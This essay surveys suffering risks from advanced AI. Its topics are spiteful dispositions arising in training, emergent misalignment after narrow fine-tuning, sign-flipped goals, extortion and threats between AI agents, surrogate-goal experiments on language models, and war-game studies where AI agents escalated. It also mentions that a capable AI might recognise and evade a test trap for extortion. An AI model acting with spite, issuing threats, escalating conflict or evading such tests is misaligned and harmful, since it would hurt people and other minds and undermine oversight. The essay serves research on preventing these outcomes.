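The essay also reports a survey about retribution. Researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question asked whether people should create hell if it does not exist, and punish all evil people there forever. The researchers counted respondents who agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said at least 1% of humanity deserves such a fate. These made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

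The results do not divide neatly by religion, since most people in both the UK and China are atheists or agnostics. They are also weak evidence of what anyone would do. The question was abstract, the samples came from online panels and did not represent the six populations, and the wording may have changed in translation. Many participants contradicted themselves between questions, so the researchers required consistent answers. Still, 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, and there is no upper limit to the suffering an endless punishment could cause.

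Agreement with the proposal to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism. Sadism so measured accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the answers. Careless answers would weaken any correlation, but the figure fits the idea that most people who want eternal punishment believe it is just.

No serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell. Most Christians and Muslims would regard the idea as blasphemous, because they believe judgment belongs to God. The essay focuses on fanatics who misread their scriptures or want to make them literally true. It also describes a sycophantic superintelligence that confirms whatever its user believes. If the user expected hell to exist, the AI might create one unasked. These scenarios are highly speculative, and the essay presents them as conceivable rather than likely.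 Secular people have similar impulses. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for a compassionate view of human nature, opens the book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell.

### What AI adds to tyranny

Dictators have always needed soldiers, guards and informers, any of whom might refuse an order, leak a secret or join a coup. AI systems that watched the population, censored its messages and controlled the weapons could do their work without refusing.

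The most totalitarian regimes have been hard to overthrow from within, even though they relied on human helpers. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The ruler's death has been the other main limit on tyranny, and technology might remove it through radical life extension or by running the ruler's mind on a computer. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading and a well-aligned AI that reliably did what he wanted. Nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic ruler, and the AI's reliability would make things worse.

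There are reasons to expect fanatics to lose. Fanatical regimes control only a small part of the world economy, and open societies attract talented people from closed ones. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics who insist on AIs that share their dogmas may fall behind competitors with truth-seeking AIs. But fanatics could cause vast suffering without winning outright. If humanity could reach 50 million galaxies, a regime with 1% of them would have 500,000. Neighbours who disapproved might be unable to intervene if defence were much easier than attack, just as nuclear weapons help protect North Korea today. For this to become an s-risk, the regime would have to survive the arrival of advanced AI, settle space, keep its values and spend a good part of its wealth on punishment. Nobody has put credible probabilities on these steps.

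Malevolent people could also influence the future without becoming rulers. Some methods of aligning AI rely on feedback from a few human overseers, and the first people to have their brains emulated might be copied millions of times. Althaus and Baumann suggest screening both groups especially carefully.

### How training could produce spite

An AI might also come to want others to suffer even if no cruel human made it that way. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This is broader than a desire to cause pain. For example, an AI could spite a paperclip maximiser by melting paperclips. Spite leads to suffering only if its targets can suffer, but nearly all sentient beings strongly prefer to avoid pain, so hurting them is an obvious way to frustrate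 their preferences.

Competition is one possible source. Suppose an AI in a training game has 10 points and its rival has 14. The AI can either earn 3 points or give up 1 point to sabotage its rival, which then loses 6.

| Move | AI's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Earn | 13 | 14 |
| Sabotage | 9 | 8 |

A developer who selects AIs for their own scores in a game will favour earning, but one who keeps whichever player finishes first will favour sabotage, even though it leaves both players poorer. After many games judged the second way, an AI might value harm to its rivals as an end in itself, much as people enjoy sugar without thinking about calories.

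Spite can also benefit an AI because others know about it. Rivals may give way to an AI that will retaliate no matter what it loses by doing so. Training might then make the punishments far too harsh, because they are never carried out. If no AI in a group ever betrays another because all of them would punish a single betrayal forever, the punishment never happens during training, so training can't correct it. The first betrayal after training could trigger it.

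A third source is imitation. People sometimes take revenge even when they gain nothing from it, and a review that Macé and colleagues cite suggests that they don't consciously think about deterrence when they do. An AI that learns from human behaviour may learn to do the same. DiGiovanni gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed vengeful tendencies in 2023. Finally, a harmless or useful disposition might generalise badly. For example, an AI trained to deter cheats might end up punishing anyone who annoys it.

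Macé and colleagues suggest some low-effort precautions. Developers could select AIs for their own scores rather than for beating others, remove vengeful examples from the training data, and search for situations that provoke spite. An AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, so testers need a way to distinguish spite from sensible deterrence. A more fundamental difficulty is that nobody knows whether the dispositions an AI acquires early in training persist in its final goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can make a misaligned AI less spiteful, but they have found no strong reason to rule it out.

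Experiments on language models provide some evidence that malice can emerge without anyone intending it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned something about the character of a person who would secretly give a user dangerous code. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program later found that the personas of language models can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. As a remedy, they proposed deliberately making the persona evil during training, which may leave the model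 less evil afterwards.

These experiments show that narrow training can make a model malicious in ways its developers did not choose, but not that the model values suffering. A wish to enslave people is a wish for control, and a model that answers some questions like a villain may have no lasting goal that it would pursue for months or make sacrifices for.

### Near misses and sign errors

A near miss could turn an almost perfect goal into a bad one in a single step, whereas training an AI for spite would give it a bad goal gradually. Suppose that *V* scores every possible future by human values. An AI that represents *V* accurately and tries to maximise it would be what its makers hoped for. If an error reverses the sign, the AI maximises −*V* and seeks the future that is worst by human values. The scores below are invented.

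| Future | *V* | −*V* | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing civilisations | 100 | −100 | 5 |
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifeless universe full of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Universe full of torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

The AI that maximises *V* chooses the flourishing civilisations, and the one with the sign error chooses torment. A paperclip maximiser chooses the lifeless universe, or the empty one if its goal is reversed. Neither version seeks torment for its own sake, because the paperclip goal contains no information about what causes suffering. A paperclip maximiser might still cause suffering as a by-product, as in the incidental scenarios.

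In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik concludes from such cases that the more accurately people specify their values, the more accurately a reversed AI can violate them. If campaigners persuaded everyone to care about insects, for example, a reversed AI would torment insects too.

Tomasik regards the simple sign error as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the computer's memory, but error-correcting memory guards against that. People make sign errors too, so separate teams could specify the goal independently and compare their results. Relying on the AI's intelligence would not be enough, because a superintelligence would surely realise what its makers had meant but might not care.

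Errors of this kind do happen. In 2016, Charles Delavan, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, was asked about a suspicious email to its chairman, John Podesta. Delavan replied that the email was legitimate, but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account after this reply, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

A closer precedent comes from OpenAI, where Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model in 2019 to avoid text that people rated poorly. DiGiovanni recounts that a bug made the model maximise such text instead. The stakes were low because the model could only write. The episode shows that a reversed goal can get through a real training process at a leading laboratory. It does not show whether one could get through the checks on a far more powerful system, and a model that suddenly produces the worst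 text possible is easy to notice.

### Flawed realisation

Most mistakes in specifying human values would be more complicated than a reversed sign. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" for a future shaped by an AI that gets human values mostly right, except for a flaw that drastically changes the result. They worry especially about AIs that learn values from people's past and present attitudes. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, and they thought preventing the dreams was more important than preventing the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like this could preserve a great deal of suffering for reasons that almost nobody would now accept. It might also learn the human habit of celebrating cruelty.

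In Tomasik's example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI is slightly wrong about what a happy mind is, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than after a sign error, because nothing in this future is designed to make the suffering as bad as possible.

Whether a near miss is agential or incidental depends on the goal the AI ends up with because of the mistake. An AI that maximises −*V* would score lower if its victims felt nothing, so the risk is agential, whatever its makers wanted. It is also an accident from the makers' point of view, but whether they intended the outcome is a separate distinction.

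The suffering of the depressed minds, by contrast, is incidental, because their creator wants minds of a certain design and would be just as satisfied if that design turned out to be happy. The same goes for the Victorian case, where the pain is accepted in order to prevent the dreams. DiGiovanni, however, lists an AI with a flawed conception of happiness among the agential risks, because it could intentionally maximise the number of suffering minds. This is right for one version of the mistake, in which the AI has somehow learned that happiness consists of agony. Such an AI would be aiming at suffering, because a mind without agony would fail to meet its goal.

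### Keeping designs away from the worst goals

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes guarding against sign errors by building AIs whose designs are far from any disastrous one. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an AI that brings about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A single sign error could make an AI with a complete representation of *V* do this. Anyone who wants to extort something from the AI could also use that representation as a description of the worst possible threat.

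Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy. Suppose the AI's goal is *V* + *W*, where *W* gives a score of −2,000 to a universe covered in pieces of paper with a meaningless code on them. If the sign of the whole goal flips, torment scores 1,000 but the papers score 2,000, so the AI covers the universe in harmless paper. But before any flip occurs, the AI can work out that nobody would make these papers if its goal did not mention them. The easiest way to prevent them is to leave *W* out when it designs its successor, which then has *V* alone and no protection. A better decoy would be an otherwise unimportant event that is bound to happen occasionally anyway, though *W* must not be so strong that the AI neglects everything else to prevent it.

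Yudkowsky's preferred solution is never to give early AI systems a full account of human values. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect that its operators had not approved. If people had to label outcomes for it, they could give death and fates worse than death the same label. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information needed to find anything worse. He thinks designers can stay further from fates worse than death than from extinction, because fates worse than death are a much smaller target, while any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it.

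Readers of the Arbital entry raised two good objections. First, an AI that cannot tell death from something worse will not choose the lesser evil when those are the only options, and it would ignore a severely ill person who begged to die. Second, it is hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate. To learn that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain.

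Baumann takes a nearly opposite approach in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. One safety measure it suggests is adding a "never cause suffering" component to the AI's reward function, strong enough that no other goal could outweigh it. Unlike Yudkowsky's approach, this would protect against an AI that is merely indifferent to suffering. But it makes suffering the most important thing in the AI's goal, so a sign error would be catastrophic. Baumann also suggests training a separate network to recognise actions that would cause suffering and shut the AI down, which avoids much of this problem. A detector wired backwards would let suffering through, but it would not give the AI a reason to seek it.

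### Whether partial alignment raises the risk

If only an AI close to human values can narrowly miss them, research that brings AIs closer could increase the danger before reducing it. Let *p* be the probability that an AI's goal is modelled on human values, and *q* the probability that such a goal is correct. The probability of a near miss is then *p*(1 − *q*).

| Alignment research | *p* | *q* | Near miss |
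|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0% |
| Some | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| A great deal | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

These invented numbers follow the curve Tomasik describes, which starts at zero, rises to a peak and falls again. More research makes near misses more likely before the peak and less likely after it, and nobody knows which side humanity is on. Most near misses would be much milder than a reversed sign, so the total probability of a near miss matters less than the probability of the worst cases.

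Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show how bad those cases are. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. A perfect effort to prevent suffering could then remove only that millionth, while a sign error could produce the maximum. If caring about suffering made such an error possible, and its probability were above one in a million, the concern would do more harm than good on average. This result depends on the guess of one millionth and on the assumption that no sign error would occur without the concern. A classical utilitarian AI with its goal reversed would create just as much misery, because its original goal also counts suffering as bad. Tomasik does not claim to know whether the conclusion is true, and suspects that concern for suffering does good at least among people who can study such problems. He is less sure about writing it explicitly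 into an AI's goal.

The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. An AI that missed human values entirely would be willing to simulate animals being eaten alive if the results were useful, whereas one that missed them narrowly might at least know to avoid the worst agonies. The second AI might also be mistaken about what sentience is, and so create few minds that can suffer. Tomasik therefore doesn't think near misses are obviously worse overall than complete failures.

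It is also doubtful that anyone could choose the left end of the curve. Companies want AIs that do what customers ask, so they will try to align them regardless of what people worried about s-risks do. If the most careful researchers withdrew, *p* might hardly change while *q* fell.

DiGiovanni argues that successful alignment would prevent an indifferent AI from exploiting suffering minds and would give people time to think before they settled space. But DiGiovanni also argues that it could give a malevolent ruler a reliable tool, and that an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without much concern for its welfare. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be a robust way of reducing s-risks. Tomasik thinks that people who fear near misses can achieve more by studying how to avoid them, including through Yudkowsky's separation principle, than by trying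 to increase or decrease alignment research as a whole.

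## Threats and conflict between AI systems

Agents that compete for the same resources can cause suffering that none of them wants, as Daniel pointed out in the 2017 talk. For example, two AIs might share a galaxy and both mildly dislike suffering. One threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless the other hands over some stars. The other refuses, and the first carries out the threat so that others will believe its future threats. Both AIs would have preferred almost any division of the stars to this outcome, and both were intelligent enough to know it, so their failure to make a deal needs explaining.

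### The bargaining range

Wars between states pose the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting is costly, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and save the cost. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost each side *f*. On average, A would get *p* − *f* from a war and B would get 1 − *p* − *f*. A peaceful split that gives A a share *x* is better for both when

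*p* − *f* < *x* < *p* + *f*.

If system A would win a war against system B with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, is the combined loss from fighting, so a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

Fearon argues that both sides can expect to gain more than they lose from a war and still prefer a settlement, so the popular explanation that they fight because they expect a net gain is incomplete. A expects to come out 0.5 ahead by fighting, but B would rather hand over 0.6 than fight, so A could get more without a war. The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling with the stakes, that they can divide the stakes as finely as they like, and that neither values the other's losses. Spite would narrow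 the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, because a spiteful side counts some of the damage as a benefit.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIs serving people with opposed interests can come into conflict even if each AI is perfectly aligned with its owner. The paper defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly different goals in which one could be made better off without making another worse off.

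### What each side hides

Two sides may disagree about who would win a conflict. If each would lose a tenth of the disputed value by fighting, and A thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 while B thinks its own is 0.65, A will accept no less than 0.5 of the total and B no less than 0.55. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no split satisfies both. With the same losses, no acceptable split exists whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

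Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know if they had no reason to lie. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and the war would cost A 0.1. A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.1 (a strong B) or 0.3 (a weak B). To avoid war, a strong B would let A have up to 0.7 of the prize, and a weak B up to 0.9. A can safely demand 0.7, or it can demand 0.9 and fight if B turns out to be strong, which is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If B is weak with probability 0.6, demanding 0.9 earns A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so A does this and accepts a 40% chance of war. A strong B can't prevent the war just by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing.

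Secrecy can also have military value. Many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and a historian whom Fearon quotes suggests that Japan's policy of concealment may have contributed to this.

Advanced AI could make it easier for rivals to be honest with each other. Two AIs might let each other inspect their code, or share their secrets with a neutral system that reports only which of them would probably win a conflict. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems could mediate disputes, monitor agreements and search through far more possible settlements than human negotiators can. But inspection helps only if an AI is actually running the code it shows, and an AI that opens itself to a rival may also reveal how to attack it. Rapid progress also creates new secrets, since people outside a laboratory may not know what its latest system can do.

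Even when neither side has private information, the two may insist on different deals. If A considers 0.65 a fair share for itself and B thinks A should get 0.55, both sides prefer either split to fighting, but they will fight if neither gives way. Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI trained against negotiators who all bargain the same way may be badly overconfident about what a new opponent will accept.

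### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can also fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is about to build a much better AI, after which A's chance will fall to 0.2. B will then never need to leave A more than a 0.3 share. B can promise A a 0.6 share forever, and both would prefer that to a war today, but A knows B will have no reason to keep the promise once B is stronger.

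B could try to compensate A in advance. If the time before the shift accounts for a tenth of the territory's total value, B can credibly offer at most all of the territory now and 0.3 of it afterwards, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to A. A gets 0.5 by attacking at once, so it attacks. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and transformative AI, this can happen even if both sides have complete information and the stakes are divisible.

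*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory of war to the period before advanced AI shifts the balance of power, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The danger is greatest if people expect the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent advantage, because the loser could never renegotiate.

AI might make agreements easier to keep after the shift, because an AI may be able to bind itself in ways that no government can. For example, it could run a program that automatically hands over resources if the AI breaks an agreement. Hammond and colleagues call this ability "dual-use" because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

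Fearon also considers indivisible stakes as an obstacle to agreement, but finds this explanation less convincing. In the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War, only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have proposed that two candidates alternate. Usually the sides can add money or other issues to the deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts without fighting.

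A lottery that gave A the whole territory with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better than war for both. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.3 from fighting, so the lottery works only if B can commit to accepting the result. AIs that could make binding commitments might also solve this problem, and resources such as energy and computing time are easier to divide than a throne.

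### A threat in numbers

A failed bargain between two AIs need not cause suffering, because they could fight a war with unfeeling machines. Threats carry a greater risk of suffering, because a threatener looks for whatever its target most wants to avoid, which may be suffering.

Suppose a threatener demands 20 from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can do something that costs the target 50 and costs the threatener 1. Let *q* be the probability that the target gives in. If the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal, its average gain is

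20*q* − (1 − *q*) = 21*q* − 1,

so the threat pays whenever *q* is greater than 1/21, or just under 5%. The threshold is low because the threat is cheap to carry out. If carrying it out cost 20 instead of 1, the target would have to give in more than half the time.

The target loses 20 if it gives in, and 50 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Considering only this case, the target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the threatener will follow through. It has some reason to doubt this, because once it has refused, the threatener loses 1 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. To make the threat credible, the threatener therefore has to bind itself in advance or have a reputation to protect.

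A credible policy of refusal can prevent threats. If the threatener knows that the target will never give in (*q* = 0), it expects to lose 1 by making a threat, so it makes none and the target loses nothing. But the policy has to be almost perfect, because a threatener still gains an average of 0.05 per threat if the target gives in 5% of the time.

To deter threats, refusal also has to be visible to the threatener. Suppose that 100 targets look alike, but 10 will pay and 90 never will. A threatener that threatens all 100 collects 200 from those who pay and spends 90 on punishing the others, for a profit of 110. The 90 who refuse lose 4,500 between them. Their policy is sound, but it does not protect them because the threatener cannot tell them apart from the targets who will pay.

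A further danger is that both sides commit themselves before either has seen what the other has done.

| | Target is free to give in | Target has bound itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener has bound itself to punish refusal | Threatener +20, target −20 | Threatener −1, target −50 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the threatener commits first and the target sees this, the target does best to give in, whereas if the target visibly commits first to refusing, the threatener does best to make no threat. Each therefore has a reason to commit quickly, and if both do so before seeing the other's commitment, they end up in the top right cell, the worst outcome for both. AIs might be especially prone to this because they can commit quickly and firmly, perhaps before they know much about the other party. Hammond and colleagues include rigid and mistaken commitments among the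 risks of advanced AI, and suggest studying whether to limit the commitments that AI agents can make or to keep humans involved. A limit would need careful design, because the commitment to refuse is also the target's main defence.

### Why compassion invites threats

The figure of 50 in the model depends on what the target cares about. Nobody can extort anything from a paperclip maximiser by threatening to create suffering minds, because it loses nothing if the threat is carried out. The more an agent cares about suffering, the more it would lose, and the more it may be willing to concede. Carrying out the threat takes the same resources however much the target cares, and may take very few if the threatener can create the victims by running a simulation.

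Sotala and Gloor raise this problem for one of their own proposals, which is to give an AI a "fallback goal", a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, they warn, other superintelligences could have an incentive to create large amounts of suffering to coerce this AI.

An AI whose only goal is to prevent suffering might well work out that giving in to threats encourages more of them, and refuse. But it would have to convince every potential threatener that it would keep refusing even while a billion minds suffered. It would also still face threateners that could not tell that it would refuse, or that had already committed to their threats.

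Compassionate people, and any AI that faithfully represents them, face the same danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly concerned that powerful AIs, or humans assisted by AI, could make threats against altruistic values. If the threatener cares only about the threat, the victims could be simulated minds with no part in the dispute.

An AI might be safer with a different fallback goal, one that avoids risk. Baumann's list of focus areas for worst-case AI safety, which draws on work by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, mentions such a goal because a cautious AI would rather compromise than fight. Fearon's model supports this. Suppose each side values a share *x* at √*x*, so that half the territory is worth about 0.71 of the whole. With the same odds and the same costs, A now prefers any share above 0.25 to war, and B will let it have up to 0.91. The range of shares that both sides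 prefer to war is more than three times as wide as before. In the threat model, however, caution makes the target easier to extort, because it will give up a certain 20 to avoid even a modest chance of losing 50. A risk-averse AI might therefore start fewer wars but give in to more extortion.

The same list also proposes a trap for AIs that would attempt extortion. Developers could give an AI under test an apparent chance to gain power through extortion, and shut it down if it tries. But a sufficiently intelligent AI might recognise the trap.

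A ban on extortion would also need a definition, and nobody has a rigorous one. Suppose an AI runs research simulations that contain suffering and offers to stop in return for payment. This is a trade that may benefit both sides if the AI would have run the simulations anyway, but extortion if it started them to get the payment. The buyer sees the same offer either way. An agent that refused every such offer would be safe from extortion but would miss deals that reduce suffering.

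### Surrogate goals

Refusing threats puts the two sides in direct opposition, because the threatener fails to gain whatever the target saves. In 2017, Baumann proposed a less confrontational defence called a surrogate goal, an additional, harmless goal that gives threateners something else to target. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a business owner whose AI cares as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn its own money instead of running the advertisements. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

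In the model above, suppose the target's AI gives in to one threat in ten. Its owner now makes it care as much about the threatener burning 1 unit of its own resources as about the original harm.

| | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| What follows a refusal | The target loses 50 | The threatener burns 1 |
| Threatener's average gain | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Average loss by the AI's goals | 47 | 47 |
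| Average loss to its owner | 47 | 2 |

The threatener's prospects are unchanged, so it has no reason to resist the arrangement. The owner still loses 20 whenever the AI gives in, but never loses the 50. Surrogate goals are therefore a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in the instructions people give their agents that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone. The owner doesn't need to know how often the AI would give in or whether a threat is likely. This is an advantage over paying off the threatener, which would require the owner to guess the right price.

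The method depends on the threatener believing that the AI has the surrogate goal. The threatener also needs a reason to switch to threatening that goal, because both threats earn it the same 1.1. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. If the AI gave in to 9% of those threats instead of 10%, they would earn the threatener only 0.89. But a threatener that had not noticed the surrogate goal would then be refused more often and do more real harm.

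Carrying out either threat must also be equally bad for the threatener. Suppose the threatener dislikes suffering a little, so that creating it lowers the threatener's utility by 5 in total rather than 1. The original threat would then be worth making only if the target gave in more than 20% of the time. If carrying out the surrogate threat lowered the threatener's utility by only 1, this threshold would fall to under 5%, and the surrogate could attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

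Finding a suitable surrogate is harder outside a simple model. A threat may affect a third party whom the surrogate would not. The target may also be able to do something other than pay or refuse, such as run its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

Surrogate goals resemble a decoy that Yudkowsky considered as protection against sign errors. An AI had an incentive to remove that decoy from its successors. In the simple threat model, it has no such incentive to remove a surrogate goal, because threateners would then go back to the original threat, which the AI considers equally bad.

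### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In work partly funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A good method should make the model give in to both threats equally often, without changing anything else it does.

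The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the desired answers. A third method divided the task into steps. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and finally answered the translated version in a new conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. The new conversation matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the text it is given shows that nobody will get hurt. A fourth method added training on the translation step.

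Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They show that developers can build the required behaviour into a language model. However, the owner is protected only if a threatener believes in the surrogate goal and switches to threatening it, which the experiments did not test.

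While preparing the experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues also found that some models seemed inclined by default never to give in to threats. Others gave in about as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers suggest that pointless threats were rare in the models' training data, where people who make strange threats usually have a reason to think they will work. The team had to rewrite the prompts to get behaviour varied and sensible enough to study. Neither default is a considered bargaining policy, and a model that gives in to every threat is easy to exploit.

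### How AI agents treat one another

Other experiments have examined whether language models cooperate when their interests differ. In one, described by Hammond and colleagues, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of AI agents a shared fishing lake, a common pasture or an industrial pollution problem to manage. Each agent could gain by taking more, but the resource would collapse if they all did. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

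Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which AI agents controlled eight nations. All five models they studied escalated in some way, even when they started from a neutral position and had peaceful options. Arms races developed quickly. Other researchers found that language models were often more aggressive than people in military simulations.

How developers set up the agents also matters. Hammond and colleagues cite one experiment in which models bargained more aggressively after repeated play and self-criticism, and another in which assigning models roles was enough to produce coercion or manipulation. In a simple environment, some models developed cooperation under selection much more readily than others. This variation is mildly encouraging because it suggests developers can influence how cooperative an agent is.

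Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The agents also had nothing real to lose, and a model asked to play a nation in a crisis may produce the sort of crisis described in its training data. Over-fishing and escalation in a game are very different from threatening to make minds suffer in order to coerce a rival. Still, the results undermine the assumption that more capable agents will cooperate simply because it benefits them.

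The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. These programs were far simpler than current AI agents and made no threats, but they interacted too quickly for people to step in. AIs that exchanged threats at a similar speed could start carrying them out before their owners knew about the dispute.

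DiGiovanni recommends research on making AIs more cooperative because it is arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment work. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that this research would benefit everyone who wants to shape the long-term future, whatever their values. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers could try to remove vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking from training data. They note that most methods for getting AIs to reward one another for cooperating have worked only with fairly simple agents. A cooperative agent that could not resist extortion would be an attractive target, so the ability to cooperate and the ability to resist extortion have to develop together.

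### Agential harm or a class of its own

Baumann and DiGiovanni classify threats and conflicts between AIs as agential. Daniel lists conflict as a separate route to s-risks, alongside evil intent and accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk has described its work in both ways. One text divides s-risks into those from malevolence, accident and conflict, while another refers to agential s-risks, in which agents deliberately cause suffering.

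The case for classing harm from threats as agential is strongest when an agent carries out its threat. The agent had hoped to avoid this, and doing it leaves the agent worse off in the short term. But it creates the suffering on purpose, so the harm is agential by the two-question test. Because the harm is deliberate, more efficient technology will not prevent it, as it might prevent incidental suffering.

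A separate heading for conflict between AI systems draws attention to causes other than cruelty. Keeping sadists out of power and removing spite from training would not stop two well-meaning AIs from committing themselves to incompatible demands. Anyone who thinks of agential risks mainly in terms of cruelty may overlook such conflicts, or dismiss them because cruelty on that scale seems unlikely. The heading also groups harms that have a common origin. In a war between AIs, one side might torment simulated minds to force a surrender and run suffering worker programs to build weapons faster. The first harm is agential and the second incidental, but a peace agreement could prevent both.

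Agential risks differ in whether surrogate goals can prevent the suffering. An extortionist will accept a harmless substitute if it is just as likely to get the payment, but a sadist will not. It therefore makes sense to keep Baumann's agential class but divide it by whether the agent wants suffering as an end or as a means. The suffering in the weapons factory remains incidental, and a painless design that requires few extra resources could still prevent it even if the war went on.

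## Natural risks, where no agent causes the suffering

Natural s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale that no agent causes, such as suffering from hunger, disease, injury, bad weather and predators. Neither painless technology nor a peace agreement between AIs would help a starving wild animal, because nobody is causing its hunger. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025) cites estimates of 10^11 vertebrates on land and 10^15 in the oceans, or about 100,000 for every human. Invertebrates would add many more if they can suffer.

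Earth's wildlife alone is not an s-risk when measured against past suffering on Earth. Animals have lived here for a little over half a billion years. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, expects Earth to stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, so wildlife at present levels would add only about two to six times the suffering of the past. A natural s-risk therefore requires animals on very many planets.

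### Many offspring, early deaths

The argument that most wild animals have bad lives begins with population size. Horta and Rozas (2024) explain in *Animals and Longtermism* that in a stable population, only one offspring per parent reaches adulthood on average. The others die young, often painfully. Many species have huge numbers of offspring and invest little in each, a strategy that biologists call r-selection. Sivula's examples are trout, which lay 200 to 6,000 eggs a season, and bullfrogs, which lay 6,000 to 20,000.

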